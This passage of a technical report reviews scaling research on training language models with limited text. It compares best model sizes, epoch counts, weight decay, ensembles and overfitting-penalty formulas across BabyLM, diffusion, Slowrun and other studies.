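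L = E + A/N^α + B/D′^β

D′ = U·e^p·exp(−((e−1)/s)^γ), with s = c·U^m/N^k

U is the number of unique tokens, e is the number of epochs, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equivalent to the repeated text. The factor e^p increases D′ with each epoch, while the exponential reduces it by a growing amount. The value of s determines how soon the reduction outweighs the increase. Since N^k is in the denominator, s shrinks as the network grows, so larger networks overfit after fewer epochs. With the fitted constants, doubling the parameters cuts the number of useful epochs by about a third. On 10 million tokens, a network of 400 million parameters can train for about 70 epochs before its loss rises, and one of a billion can train for about 42.

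A best size exists because a larger network has a smaller size term but a larger data term, since it gets less out of the same text. Ni and colleagues calculate a best size of 41 million parameters for 10 million tokens, 95 million for 100 million tokens, and 222 million for a billion. For 10 million tokens, their formula gives a loss about 0.16 higher for a network four times the best size and about 0.26 higher for one a quarter of the best size.

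The researchers warn that their fit tends to underestimate the best size and overestimate the best number of epochs. In some long runs the loss fell, rose and then fell again, which the formula can't describe. Their numbers also may not carry over to ordinary language models, because diffusion training hides different tokens on each pass, which keeps repeated text useful for longer.

### The BabyLM setting

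Much of the evidence on ordinary next-token models at this scale comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text. The main track allows 100 million words and a second allows 10 million. According to *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 100 million words is about the most language that a child in the United States has encountered by the start of adolescence. The 2026 edition keeps both tracks and adds one for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

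Since 2025 the BabyLM organizers have also limited the text a model may process in training, counting repeats, to 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger. A team that uses its full text allowance can therefore train for ten epochs. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, explain that children don't hear the same sentence hundreds of times, and that more epochs had improved results in the 2024 edition, which favoured teams with more computing power. Under the new limit they saw no strong relationship between training compute and average score in the two text-only tracks. The organizers' leading baselines have about 31 million parameters for 10 million words and 120 million for 100 million words.

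### A sweep of model sizes from 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters

Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, measured the effect of model size directly in this setting. They trained 12-layer transformers for ten epochs each on 10, 25, 50 and 100 million words (about 13 million tokens per 10 million words). They varied model size from 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters by widening the networks from 256 to 3,072 values per token, without adding layers.

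They scored the networks on three tests instead of measuring loss on unseen text. BLiMP has pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and the network passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. COMPS uses similar pairs to test knowledge of the properties of things, including whether a specific kind of thing inherits the properties of its general category. LAMBADA tests whether the network can predict the last word of a passage when doing so requires the whole passage. A prediction counts as correct if every token of the word is among the network's top five choices at its position.

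The table gives the scores, in percent, of the networks with the best average over the three tests.

| Test | 10M words, 28.7M parameters | 100M words, 1.22B parameters | Effect of making the network larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 70.1 | 79.7 | Rises, then flattens early; clearest declines with the least text |
| LAMBADA | 12.5 | 50.0 | Flattens or falls with little text; favours larger networks as text grows |
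| COMPS | 52.6 | 60.7 | Still rising across much of the range with 50M and 100M words |
| Average | 45.1 | 63.5 | |

With 10 million words, the second-narrowest network, with 28.7 million parameters, had the best average. The next sizes down and up had about 13 million and 52 million parameters (calculated from the listed dimensions), so the best size is known only roughly. With 100 million words, the largest network tested did best. A best size may exist there too, but the sweep didn't reach it.

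The evidence that overfitting caused the declines is that training loss kept falling as the networks grew. If the large networks had scored worse because they were harder to train, their training loss would have been higher too. More passes over the same text also hurt the 28.7-million-parameter network, whose average score fell from 45.1 to 41.5 when Gülbahar and colleagues trained it for 146 epochs instead of ten.

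The best network for 10 million words has more than two parameters for every unique token. The Chinchilla rule gives only 0.65 million parameters for this text, or 6.5 million if tokens are counted again on each of the ten training passes. So researchers who think that a dataset sets a best model size can still recommend far larger networks than the Chinchilla rule does.

One result from the same setting seems to contradict a best size, but it covers only two sizes. *BabyLlama-2*, a 2024 entry to the challenge, compares networks of 16 million and 345 million parameters on subsets of 1 million to 100 million words. The larger network had the lower loss on every subset, and the settings were not retuned. Loss could still be lowest at a size between the two, because a network of 345 million parameters could be well past the best size and still beat one of 16 million that is well short of it.

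### Why the best size depends on the test

In a second experiment, the best model size depended on the test. Gülbahar and colleagues kept the width at 384, trained on 10 million words, and changed only the size of the embedding tables, so the models ranged from 20.2 million to 41.1 million parameters. Scores were highest at 20.2 million parameters on BLiMP, 37.2 million on LAMBADA and 41.1 million on COMPS. Scores at neighbouring sizes were close, and the COMPS scores were all between 51.9% and 52.9%, where guessing gives 50%. The COMPS result at this scale therefore means little by itself, though it fits the trend at larger budgets.

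Gülbahar and colleagues offer an explanation for COMPS that they did not test. Its questions require stored facts about which things have which properties, and more parameters can store more facts, so a large network may keep improving on COMPS after it has stopped getting better at language in general. By contrast, the same few grammatical patterns recur in almost every sentence, so a modest network can learn them from limited text, which would explain why BLiMP flattens first. The organizers' 120-million-parameter baseline, which also uses a different training method, scores 79.3% on BLiMP after training on 100 million words, and the 1.22-billion-parameter network scores 79.7%. On COMPS the gap is wider, at 58.3% against 60.7%.

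LAMBADA is the closest of the three to the training task, since both involve predicting the next token from the preceding text. Its scores changed smoothly with model size and also changed the most, from 12.5% to 50.0%. The average score, and the best size based on it, therefore depend heavily on LAMBADA. Someone who wants a network to judge grammar would choose a smaller one than someone who wants it to recall facts, even if both networks are trained on the same text.

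The choice of text mattered less. The sweep on ClimbMix, another collection of text, gave different scores but broadly the same preferred sizes.

The studies also differ in how fast the best size grows. Ten times as much text raises it by a factor of 2.3 in the diffusion runs and by a factor of at least 42 in the BabyLM sweep. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of epochs. Ni and colleagues allow hundreds of passes, enough for a large network to overfit even on a large dataset. Gülbahar and colleagues stop at ten, and a large network on 100 million words may not have overfitted by then. When they trained the 1.22-billion-parameter network for 50 epochs, its average fell from 63.5 to 56.7.

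### What regularization the studies used

All these best sizes depend on how strongly the training procedure limited overfitting. Gülbahar and colleagues treat the number of parameters as a form of regularization, because a smaller network has less room to memorize. If so, other forms of regularization could also limit memorization, and the best size found with weak regularization would be too small for training with strong regularization.

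The common forms of regularization are dropout, which sets a random share of the network's activations to zero at each training step, and weight decay, which pulls the parameters toward zero. The table lists what each study used.

| Study | Best size found | Regularization | Adjusted for each network size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | None; loss levels off | 10% dropout and early stopping | Dropout no; stopping point yes |
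| Kim and colleagues, standard recipe | Below 1.4B for 200M tokens | Choice of epochs | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | 41M for 10M tokens | Choice of epochs | Yes, through the fitted formula |
| Gülbahar and colleagues | 28.7M for 13M tokens; at least 1.22B for 130M | Weight decay of 0.1 in the layers and 0.005 elsewhere; ten epochs | No |

Kaplan and colleagues say they did not optimize regularization as they varied model and dataset size, and that doing so could change their results. Gülbahar and colleagues tuned their settings to get stable, competitive runs, but could not repeat the search for every combination of model size and text. They also compressed the embedding tables in only their three narrowest networks, which may itself have a regularizing effect. At 10 million words this made little difference, since the same network averaged 45.1 with compressed tables and 44.9 with full-sized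 ones.

Tuning the number of epochs, as Kim and colleagues did, answers only part of the objection. Xu and colleagues trained a network of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens with a weight decay of 0.1 and a tuned number of epochs, and its loss was 3.88. When they also tuned the weight decay and learning rate, the loss fell to 3.42, an improvement several times the gain that Kim and colleagues got from ten times as many parameters. The best weight decay was much higher than 0.1 at every size and on every dataset that Xu and colleagues tried, so researchers who leave it at its usual value can easily mistake weak regularization for a limit set by the data. The third group of researchers disagrees on whether heavier regularization removes the best size or only moves it higher.

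Under ordinary settings, the two estimates closest to the 10-million-token example are 28.7 million parameters, measured on slightly more text, and 41 million, from the diffusion formula. Both are more than 50 times the 0.5 million that the Chinchilla rule gives. Neither is precise enough to use without testing, but testing takes little compute at this scale. Gülbahar and colleagues trained their 28.7-million-parameter network in nine minutes on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, so a few dozen runs of that length, covering several sizes and weight decay strengths, would take an afternoon.

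## The view that larger models keep helping if regularized enough

Researchers who hold the third view think the training recipe, not the dataset, makes loss rise with model size. A larger network can memorize more, so it needs stronger regularization.

### Retuning the settings at every size

The main evidence comes from *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the study in which a 1.4-billion-parameter network did worse than a 600-million-parameter one when trained on 200 million tokens. Those runs used a weight decay of 0.1, the value OpenAI used for GPT-3 and many developers have since copied. Kim and colleagues had tuned only the learning rate and the number of epochs.

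They then tuned weight decay separately for each model size. Trying every combination would have taken too many training runs, so they began with a guess, tried the next higher and lower value of each setting, and moved to the best result. They stopped when no neighbouring value gave a lower loss.

| Parameters | Epochs, standard recipe | Epochs, retuned | Weight decay, retuned | Learning rate, retuned | Accuracy, standard recipe | Accuracy, retuned |
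|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 8 | 16 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 54.4% | 55.1% |
| 300M | 8 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| 600M | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 53.4% | 60.0% |
| 1.4B | 4 | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 54.1% | 60.7% |

The accuracy columns average three multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning, with a standard error of about 0.7 points. As models grow, accuracy hardly changes under the standard recipe but rises with retuned settings, although the last step, from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters, is within the noise. The researchers chose their settings by loss and ran these tests only at the end, so they did not tune the recipe to the tests.

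With retuned settings, loss fell at every step up to 1.4 billion parameters, or 7 parameters per unique token, which is 140 times what the Chinchilla rule allows. The researchers fitted this curve, with N in billions of parameters:

L(N) = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Since the exponent is close to 1, each doubling of the network roughly halves the gap between its loss and 3.43, the estimated loss of an infinitely large network trained on the same text. The curve gives a loss of about 3.78 at 150 million parameters and 3.47 at 1.4 billion, a drop of about 0.3 for a roughly ninefold increase in size. With the standard recipe, the same increase lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and the loss never fell below about 3.75. The standard recipe would need about twice as much text to match the retuned 1.4-billion-parameter network.

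A rough calculation shows why such a large weight decay could limit memorization. At each update, weight decay shrinks every parameter by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001, this is 0.32% per update for a weight decay of 3.2 and 0.01% for 0.1. These runs made about 800 updates per epoch. If only one passage in the dataset pushes a parameter away from zero, about 92% of that push disappears before the passage appears again with a weight decay of 3.2, compared with about 8% with 0.1. Patterns that recur throughout the text push on the parameters much more often, so weight decay erases less of their effect between occurrences.

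Settings that suit a small network do not suit a large one. When Kim and colleagues used the weight decay that worked best for the 150-million-parameter network, 0.8, at every size, loss no longer fell steadily as networks grew. When they used that network's 16 epochs at every size, loss levelled off much sooner. Comparing runs partway through training can also mislead, because with heavy weight decay the loss falls slowly at first and sharply near the end.

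Four network sizes are weak evidence for a curve with three adjustable constants. The largest network also had an unusual shape, with only 16 layers compared with 24 in the 600-million-parameter network. During peer review, the researchers added networks of 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters with more regular shapes. The curve predicted their losses to within 0.005 and 0.008, while networks of the same sizes trained with the standard recipe still overfitted.

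These extra runs show that loss does not rise noticeably up to 16 parameters per token, but they are weaker evidence that it keeps falling. The curve predicts that loss falls by only about 0.02 between 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, and runs of the same 300-million-parameter network with different random seeds varied by about 0.008.

Early stopping can also prevent the rise. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained 18 networks of 11 million to 680 million parameters on 100 million tokens, without weight decay or dropout. Larger networks generally had lower losses, even at nearly 7 parameters per token. But the gain was small, with the fitted curve falling by only about 0.27 over the whole 62-fold increase in size.

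### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts that as a model grows, its error on unseen data falls and then rises. In many experiments the error then falls a second time, a pattern called double descent. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) places the peak at the size where a model is barely able to fit its training set. A model of that size has essentially one way to fit every example, including the mistaken ones, and this may require extreme parameter values. A much larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother fit. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), larger models in the second descent reach a similar training error with solutions that can be more compressible, and so simpler.

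Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues found the pattern in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2020). In the experiments closest to the small-dataset case, they trained translation transformers of many widths on 4,000 or 18,000 pairs of German and English sentences. Fitting 18,000 pairs takes a larger network, so the peak in test loss moved to a greater width. At some widths, the network trained on 18,000 pairs had a higher test loss than the one trained on 4,000.

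Where test error peaks depends on the whole training procedure as well as the parameter count. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) explains that a network's effective complexity can also grow with the number of epochs, so test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single long run. Its example is an image classifier trained for up to 4,000 epochs on photographs, 15% of which were deliberately mislabeled.

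Double descent is strongest when researchers add wrong labels and weaker with early stopping, according to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021). *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that practices such as early stopping may be why studies of language-model scaling generally do not show double descent. Kim and colleagues' standard-recipe runs did not show a second descent either, since their networks were still overfitting at 3.2 billion parameters. So it is unsafe to assume that a poorly regularized language model will recover if it is made large enough.

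### Why tuned regularization removes the peak in regression

Double descent matters to the third view mainly because of a mathematical result about avoiding it. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) studied linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of d input values. They assumed that the inputs are independent and have equal variance, and that the true output is a weighted sum of them, with coefficients β*, plus random noise of variance σ².

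Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the squared error on the training examples plus λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. This penalty pulls the coefficients toward zero, as weight decay does in a network. With the best λ, the expected error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is the average over random training sets of

Σ σ²/(γ_i² + λ), where λ = dσ²/‖β*‖²

The sum runs over d directions in the input space, γ_i measures how much the training examples vary along direction i, and ‖β*‖² is the sum of the squared true coefficients.

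Without the penalty, and with at least as many examples as inputs, each term is σ²/γ_i². When the number of examples is close to d, some γ_i are nearly zero, so the fit amplifies the noise along those directions enormously. This produces the peak. In one of the researchers' examples, d is 500, σ² is 0.25 and ‖β*‖² is 1, so the best λ is 125. With 500 training examples, the smallest γ_i² is typically around 0.002. That one direction adds about 125 to the error without the penalty and 0.002 with it. (The calculation for this direction is the author's own.)

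The penalty also ensures that more data never hurts in this setting. Adding an example never lowers any γ_i, so no term in the sum grows.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove a similar result for model size. In their set-up, a model of size d uses d random combinations of a larger set of inputs. If the penalty λ is tuned for each d, a larger model is never worse on average than a smaller one. The result does not cover training with the same weight decay at every size.

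The theorem covers linear models whose inputs vary equally in every direction, and text doesn't vary this way. The researchers also found a case, with non-Gaussian inputs and a different kind of noise, where more data hurts even with the best λ. In their experiments, tuned regularization also reduced the peak in convolutional networks, a type used for images. The theorem gives a reason to expect steady improvement in transformers, but the evidence has to come from training runs.

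### Why averaging several networks does better

An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Kim and colleagues trained copies of their 300-million-parameter network that differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the training text. They averaged the scores the copies gave to each possible next token.

One copy had a loss of about 3.57. With K copies, the loss was roughly 3.34 + 0.23/K, approaching an estimated limit of 3.34 as K grew. This formula gives about 3.42 for three copies, which have 900 million parameters in total. That is already lower than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single network of any size.

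The best settings for a single network differ from the best settings for a member of an ensemble. With twice the epochs and half the weight decay, each 300-million-parameter network did worse alone, at about 3.71, but the estimated limit for the ensemble fell from 3.34 to 3.27. The researchers then estimated this limit for each of their four network sizes and fitted a curve through the results. The curve levelled off at 3.17, their estimate for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large networks.

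Yang and colleagues give a mathematical account of why averaging helps. For squared error in a simplified model, the expected error of K averaged networks is

S + (T − S)/K

T is the expected squared error of one network, and S is the expected product of two networks' errors on the same input. S measures the error the networks share, for instance because they trained on the same dataset. The rest, T − S, comes from the random choices made in each run, and averaging the predictions of more networks shrinks it toward zero. If T is 1 and S is 0.6, averaging four networks gives an expected squared error of 0.7, and no number of networks can get below 0.6.

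In one test, 20 copies of an 85-million-parameter language model were trained on 20 million tokens. When the outputs of K copies were averaged, the part of the loss that averaging could remove shrank almost exactly as 1/K. This part stayed nearly constant for the first 1,000 updates and was about ten times larger by the fortieth epoch. Much of what looks like overfitting in a long run therefore differs from copy to copy. This fits the finding that ensemble members do best with more epochs and less weight decay.

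Kim and colleagues cite another explanation, by Allen-Zhu and Li. Data often contains several features that are each enough to make a prediction. One network tends to learn one of them, while separately trained networks learn different ones. On this account, training the copies jointly should lose most of the benefit, and it did in an early experiment, where ten jointly trained copies beat a single network by only 0.02.

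Ensembles also did better than larger networks for the same compute. On 100 million tokens, Yang and colleagues compared an ensemble of four 85-million-parameter networks with one network of twice the width, which has four times the parameters. The ensemble's loss was 0.16 lower, but none of the networks used weight decay, which favours ensembles in this comparison. Kim and colleagues made a fairer comparison by retuning each single network, and ensembles still did better. But they note that some theoretical models predict no advantage for ensembles over a single larger model.

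This changes the third view somewhat. Adding parameters keeps helping, but beyond a certain size it is better to put them into separate networks.

### NanoGPT Slowrun

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open competition, has tested these methods on half as much text, 100 million tokens from the web. It ranks entrants by loss on unseen text. The unlimited track barely restricts compute, with an initial cap of 64 data-centre chips for a week.

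The organizers saw the same rise in loss when they built their starting model. Without enough regularization, a network of 1.4 billion parameters beat one of 2.7 billion. With a weight decay of 1.6, larger networks again did better, and 10% dropout helped further. In the 2.7-billion-parameter network, the layers hold only 1.2 billion parameters, and embedding tables hold most of the rest.

| Date in 2026 | Entry in the unlimited track | Loss |
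|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One 2.7B network | 3.402 |
| 27 February | Eight such networks, averaged | 3.264 |
| 7 March | Changed architecture, longer training, each network also learns from the previous one | 3.126 |
| 19 March | More repeated layers, larger networks, new settings | 3.045 |
| 23 April | Larger ensemble, further changes to architecture and optimizer | 3.001 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the main change was from one network to eight. The loss fell by 0.14. By 19 March the ensemble had 18 billion parameters, split among networks of 1.8 billion each. Q Labs reported that it matched an ordinary model trained on a billion tokens, ten times as much text as the ensemble used.

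Members of the same group later tested the method more carefully. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained eight 1.8-billion-parameter networks for 32 epochs each and got a loss of 3.048. They then divided the same total of 256 epochs between two long runs, saving a copy of the network every two epochs. Within each run they repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate so that the copies would differ, and trained each new copy partly to imitate the one before. A weighted average of the 128 copies had a loss of 3.003. With 960 epochs over five runs, the loss reached 2.987.

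The competition is better evidence for ensembles and regularization than for large single networks. Its entries change the architecture, optimizer and training schedule along with the number of parameters, and these changes lowered the loss a great deal on their own. In the one-hour track, the loss of single networks fell from 3.402 to 3.195 in two months, and by April the record holder had 1.4 billion parameters, about half as many as the starting model. Entrants also compete on a single validation set, so some of the gains may come from choices that happen to suit it.

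### What the extra parameters cost

All these comparisons give little or no weight to compute. For 200 million tokens, the Chinchilla rule calls for a model with 10 million parameters, which takes about 1.2×10^16 FLOPs to train for one pass. Training 1.4 billion parameters for eight epochs takes about 1.3×10^19 FLOPs, roughly 1,100 times as much, before counting the many runs needed to find the settings. With fresh text, the same compute would train a model with about 330 million parameters on 6.7 billion tokens. Training such a large model on so little text makes sense only when more text is unavailable or costs more than the compute.

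Even after training, an ensemble of eight networks needs eight forward passes for every token it predicts, which Mandal and colleagues call prohibitive for many uses.

Distillation, in which one network learns from the output of another, can reduce the computation required. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter networks generate new text, then trained one network of the same size on a mixture of the real and generated text. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for a retuned network of the same size trained on the real text alone. The student processed 33.4 billion tokens in training, about nine tenths of them generated. So a 300-million-parameter network could represent most of what the ensemble had learned, but it did not learn this from the original text alone.

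The limits are uncertain, and the researchers advise taking them "with a grain of salt". The estimate of 3.43 moved by at most 0.02 when they repeated the fit with other random seeds, much less than its distance from 3.34. They did not test the 3.17 estimate in the same way, and it comes from a curve fitted to other fitted limits. By their estimate, the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match 3.17, and 3.75 times as much to match the best ensemble they actually trained, which had five networks of 1.4 billion parameters.

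### Datasets near 10 million tokens

The smallest dataset Kim and colleagues used is 20 times larger than the 10-million-token example, and the one in the Slowrun is ten times larger. Yang and colleagues trained a network on 10 million tokens, but only at 85 million parameters, so their result doesn't show which size is best. They also trained seven sizes on 20 million tokens. A formula in which loss can only fall as networks grow closely fit these runs and their larger ones, which is evidence against a steep rise in loss with network size at 20 million tokens. There could still be a small rise, because most of the variation the formula explains comes from the amount of text.

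The settings that Kim and colleagues found suggest where to start. The best weight decay rose with model size and fell with the amount of text. When model size and the amount of text grew together, it stayed near 0.8, with about 16 epochs, on datasets from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. If the pattern holds for smaller datasets, a network trained on 10 million tokens would need about the same settings at 7.5 million parameters, and a weight decay of about 3.2 with eight epochs at 70 million.

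Compute is a much weaker objection at this scale. At the speed of the 28.7-million-parameter BabyLM run, training the 70-million-parameter network would take about 15 minutes on one chip.

None of these studies includes the experiment that would decide between the second and third views on so little text. Gülbahar and colleagues used the same weight decay for every network size in their BabyLM sweep. If they retuned weight decay, learning rate and epochs for each network, then under the third view the networks of 52 million parameters and more should overtake the 28.7-million-parameter one. If the best size increased but networks beyond it still did worse, the dataset would still set a limit, though a higher one than the original sweep found.

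## Whether extra compute should buy more passes or more parameters

With a fixed dataset and a limited compute budget, training a larger network means making fewer passes over the text. Training N parameters for E epochs on U unique tokens takes about 6 × N × U × E operations, so the budget determines the product of N and E. With 250 million tokens and 5×10^18 FLOPs, that product is about 3.3 billion, which allows roughly 280 million parameters for 12 epochs or 700 million for 5. Two research groups have each fitted a formula to hundreds of training runs and reached opposite recommendations.

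### Repeated text as discounted fresh text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 networks of 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for over a thousand epochs. They kept the Chinchilla loss formula but replaced the number of training tokens with effective data, the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as the repeated text.

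To calculate it, they assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. If a repeat keeps 75% of the previous value, five epochs are worth 1 + 0.75 + 0.56 + 0.42 + 0.32 = 3.05 epochs of fresh text. They then replaced the sum with a smooth curve:

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − exp(−R/R*))

R is the number of extra epochs after the first, and R* sets how fast repeats lose their value. While R is much smaller than R*, D′ is close to U(1 + R), so repeated text counts almost as much as new text. As R grows, D′ levels off at U(1 + R*). In the example, R* is 3, and the curve gives 3.21 instead of 3.05, which changes the data term of the loss by less than 2%.

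A fit to 182 of the runs gave an R* of 15.4, the constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses value. With this value, four epochs are worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, 16 epochs are worth 10.6, and no number of epochs is worth more than 16.4. The researchers applied the same formula to parameters. They started from the best size for a single pass, about one parameter for every 20 unique tokens, and let parameters beyond it lose value with a constant of 5.3. Under this formula, a network counts as at most 6.3 times the single-pass size. For 250 million tokens, that ceiling is about 80 million parameters, however large the real network is.

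In the study's best-known result, a network of 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same network trained once on 178 billion tokens. On 19 language tasks, the researchers found no significant difference up to about four epochs. Further epochs helped until about the sixteenth. At 44 epochs, the loss rose partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated it.

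Extra parameters lose their value sooner than extra epochs because their decay constant is smaller (5.3 against 15.4). Muennighoff and colleagues therefore advised spending additional compute on both, but slightly more of it on epochs. They tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3×10^21 FLOPs. A network of 6.3 billion parameters trained for 9.7 epochs had a loss of 2.359, against 2.376 for one of 8.7 billion trained for 7.1 epochs. The smaller network also scored higher on the language tasks (25.9 against 23.5). However, about 1.5 of those 2.4 points come from a single task with 56 questions, and they trained each network only once.

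### The overfitting penalty

Under the effective-data formula, training on a dataset many times never gives a higher loss than training on it once. Muennighoff and colleagues knew that real runs break this rule. They left the rise in loss out of the formula because a developer can avoid it by stopping early or using a smaller network, and they suspected that better regularization would prevent it.

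In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) added the rise to the formula. They trained networks of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the losses of the other runs as if every repeated token were new. The actual losses were higher than predicted, and the gap was larger for bigger networks, smaller datasets and more epochs.

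Their simplest formula adds this gap as a penalty with one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

The data term counts repeated tokens in full, and the penalty accounts for the overfitting they cause. With a standard weight decay of 0.1, the penalty coefficient P is 0.023. A network with 250 million parameters trained for eight epochs on 200 million tokens has 1.25 parameters per unique token and seven extra epochs, so its penalty is 0.023 × 7 × 1.25, or about 0.20.

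A version with two constants raises N/U to a power κ. The fitted κ is 1.05, so it hardly differs from the simple one. The full version has four constants:

penalty = P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

Here δ is 1.68, κ is 1.35 and γ is 0.64, while P has a new, much smaller value. Doubling the extra epochs multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the network multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the unique text divides it by only 1.8. The penalty for the example network is 0.135 instead of 0.20.

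The effective-data formula accounts for 58% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs, the one-constant penalty for 95% and the four-constant penalty for 99%. Lovelace and colleagues also refitted all the formulas to the runs published by Muennighoff and colleagues. On those runs, the effective-data formulas accounted for 84% to 87% of the variation, and the penalty formulas for 94% to 96%.

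### Why the best split turns back toward larger networks

The simple penalty shows why the advice changes as compute grows. K is the product of size and epochs that the budget allows. Since R is one less than the number of epochs, R·N equals K − N, and the penalty is P(K − N)/U. For a given budget, each added parameter therefore lowers the penalty by P/U, because the first epoch adds no penalty and a larger network uses more of the budget in that epoch.

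With a small compute budget, the penalty for repeating data hardly matters, because the size and data terms are steep and the best split is close to growing parameters and epochs equally. With a large budget, both terms are nearly flat around their best split, so the constant gain from a smaller penalty outweighs the loss from moving away from it, and the best number of epochs starts to fall. For 250 million tokens, the four-constant formula gives a best split of 350 million parameters and 6 epochs at 3×10^18 FLOPs, 700 million parameters and 5 epochs at 5×10^18, and 3 billion parameters and 2 epochs at 10^19.

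Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the network that each formula picks for the same data and compute. They compared the networks by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 23 means the network is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens. The table shows the results for 250 million tokens and 5×10^18 FLOPs, along with each network's size term, data term and penalty under the four-constant formula, calculated for this report.

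| Formula used to pick the network | Parameters | Epochs | Size term | Data term | Penalty | Measured loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 280M | 12 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 3.23 | 25.3 |
| Effective data | 500M | 7 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 3.17 | 23.9 |
| Overfitting penalty | 700M | 5 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.17 | 3.13 | 22.9 |

The network trained for 12 epochs has the smallest data term, but its small size and large penalty outweigh that advantage. The differences in the last column are real, since two runs of the 700-million-parameter network gave 22.90 and 22.91.

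With 500 million tokens and 10^19 FLOPs, the same three formulas led to perplexities of 18.95, 18.65 and 18.48, a much narrower spread. At 2×10^19 FLOPs the spread widened to 20.44, 19.34 and 17.73. The Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs at this larger budget, and the result was worse than with its choice at half the budget. The best result came from a network of 2.2 billion parameters, twice as large as any in the runs used for the fit.

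### Where the opposite advice came from

Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants borrowed from another study. Muennighoff and colleagues took the five Chinchilla constants from DeepMind's runs on C4, the web dataset that both teams used, and fitted only the two discount constants to their own runs. But the teams prepared the text differently and used different tokenizers and training code. The borrowed constants account for 71% of the variation in loss among the 29 runs in which Muennighoff and colleagues trained for a single epoch, with no repeated data. Constants fitted to those runs account for 99%.

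The discount on extra parameters had mostly compensated for this error. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the base formula, the constant that limits the value of extra parameters rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which effectively removes the limit. The effective-data formula then also favoured larger networks and fewer epochs.

This explains the formula but not the direct test, in which the network of 6.3 billion parameters beat the one of 8.7 billion by 0.017 in loss. That result doesn't depend on any fitted constants. The four-constant penalty formula, refitted to the data from Muennighoff and colleagues, predicts losses within 0.003 of each other, with the larger network slightly ahead (author's calculation). One pair of runs can't settle differences this small, and at that scale the choice may matter little.

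The training settings may also have made extra epochs look more valuable than they are, if the single-epoch runs made too few useful updates. The smallest network in the 100-million-token experiments, with about 7 million parameters, had a loss of 8.10 after one epoch. The best run on the same text had 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs and a loss of 3.72. The single-epoch fit by Lovelace and colleagues, extended slightly below its range, gives a loss of about 5.6 for a network of the smaller size, though with different text and a smaller vocabulary. Muennighoff and colleagues kept most settings fixed, and Porian and colleagues found that settings that suit large networks can train small ones badly.

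### What strong weight decay changes

The networks in the table above all used a weight decay of 0.1. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated the whole sweep with a weight decay of 1.0, the constant P in the simplest formula fell by about 70%, from 0.023 to 0.007, and to 0.0008 at 3.0. Using a more heavily filtered version of the same web data changed P by only 5%.

Strong weight decay also raised the loss at every compute budget in single-epoch training, and the fitted floor E went from 1.84 at a weight decay of 0.1 to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. The stronger setting is therefore better only when the budget is large enough for its smaller penalty to outweigh this increase. The four-constant formula puts the crossover at about 3.2×10^18 FLOPs for 250 million tokens and about 10^19 for 500 million. The researchers trained the best split for each setting on both sides of these points.

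| Unique tokens | FLOPs | Best split, weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity | Best split, weight decay 1.0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3×10^18 | 350M, 6 epochs | 23.38 | 350M, 6 epochs | 22.93 |
| 250M | 5×10^18 | 700M, 5 epochs | 22.91 | 550M, 6 epochs | 21.66 |
| 250M | 10^19 | 3B, 2 epochs | 23.13 | 1B, 6 epochs | 20.34 |
| 500M | 10^19 | 700M, 5 epochs | 18.52 | 830M, 4 epochs | 18.75 |
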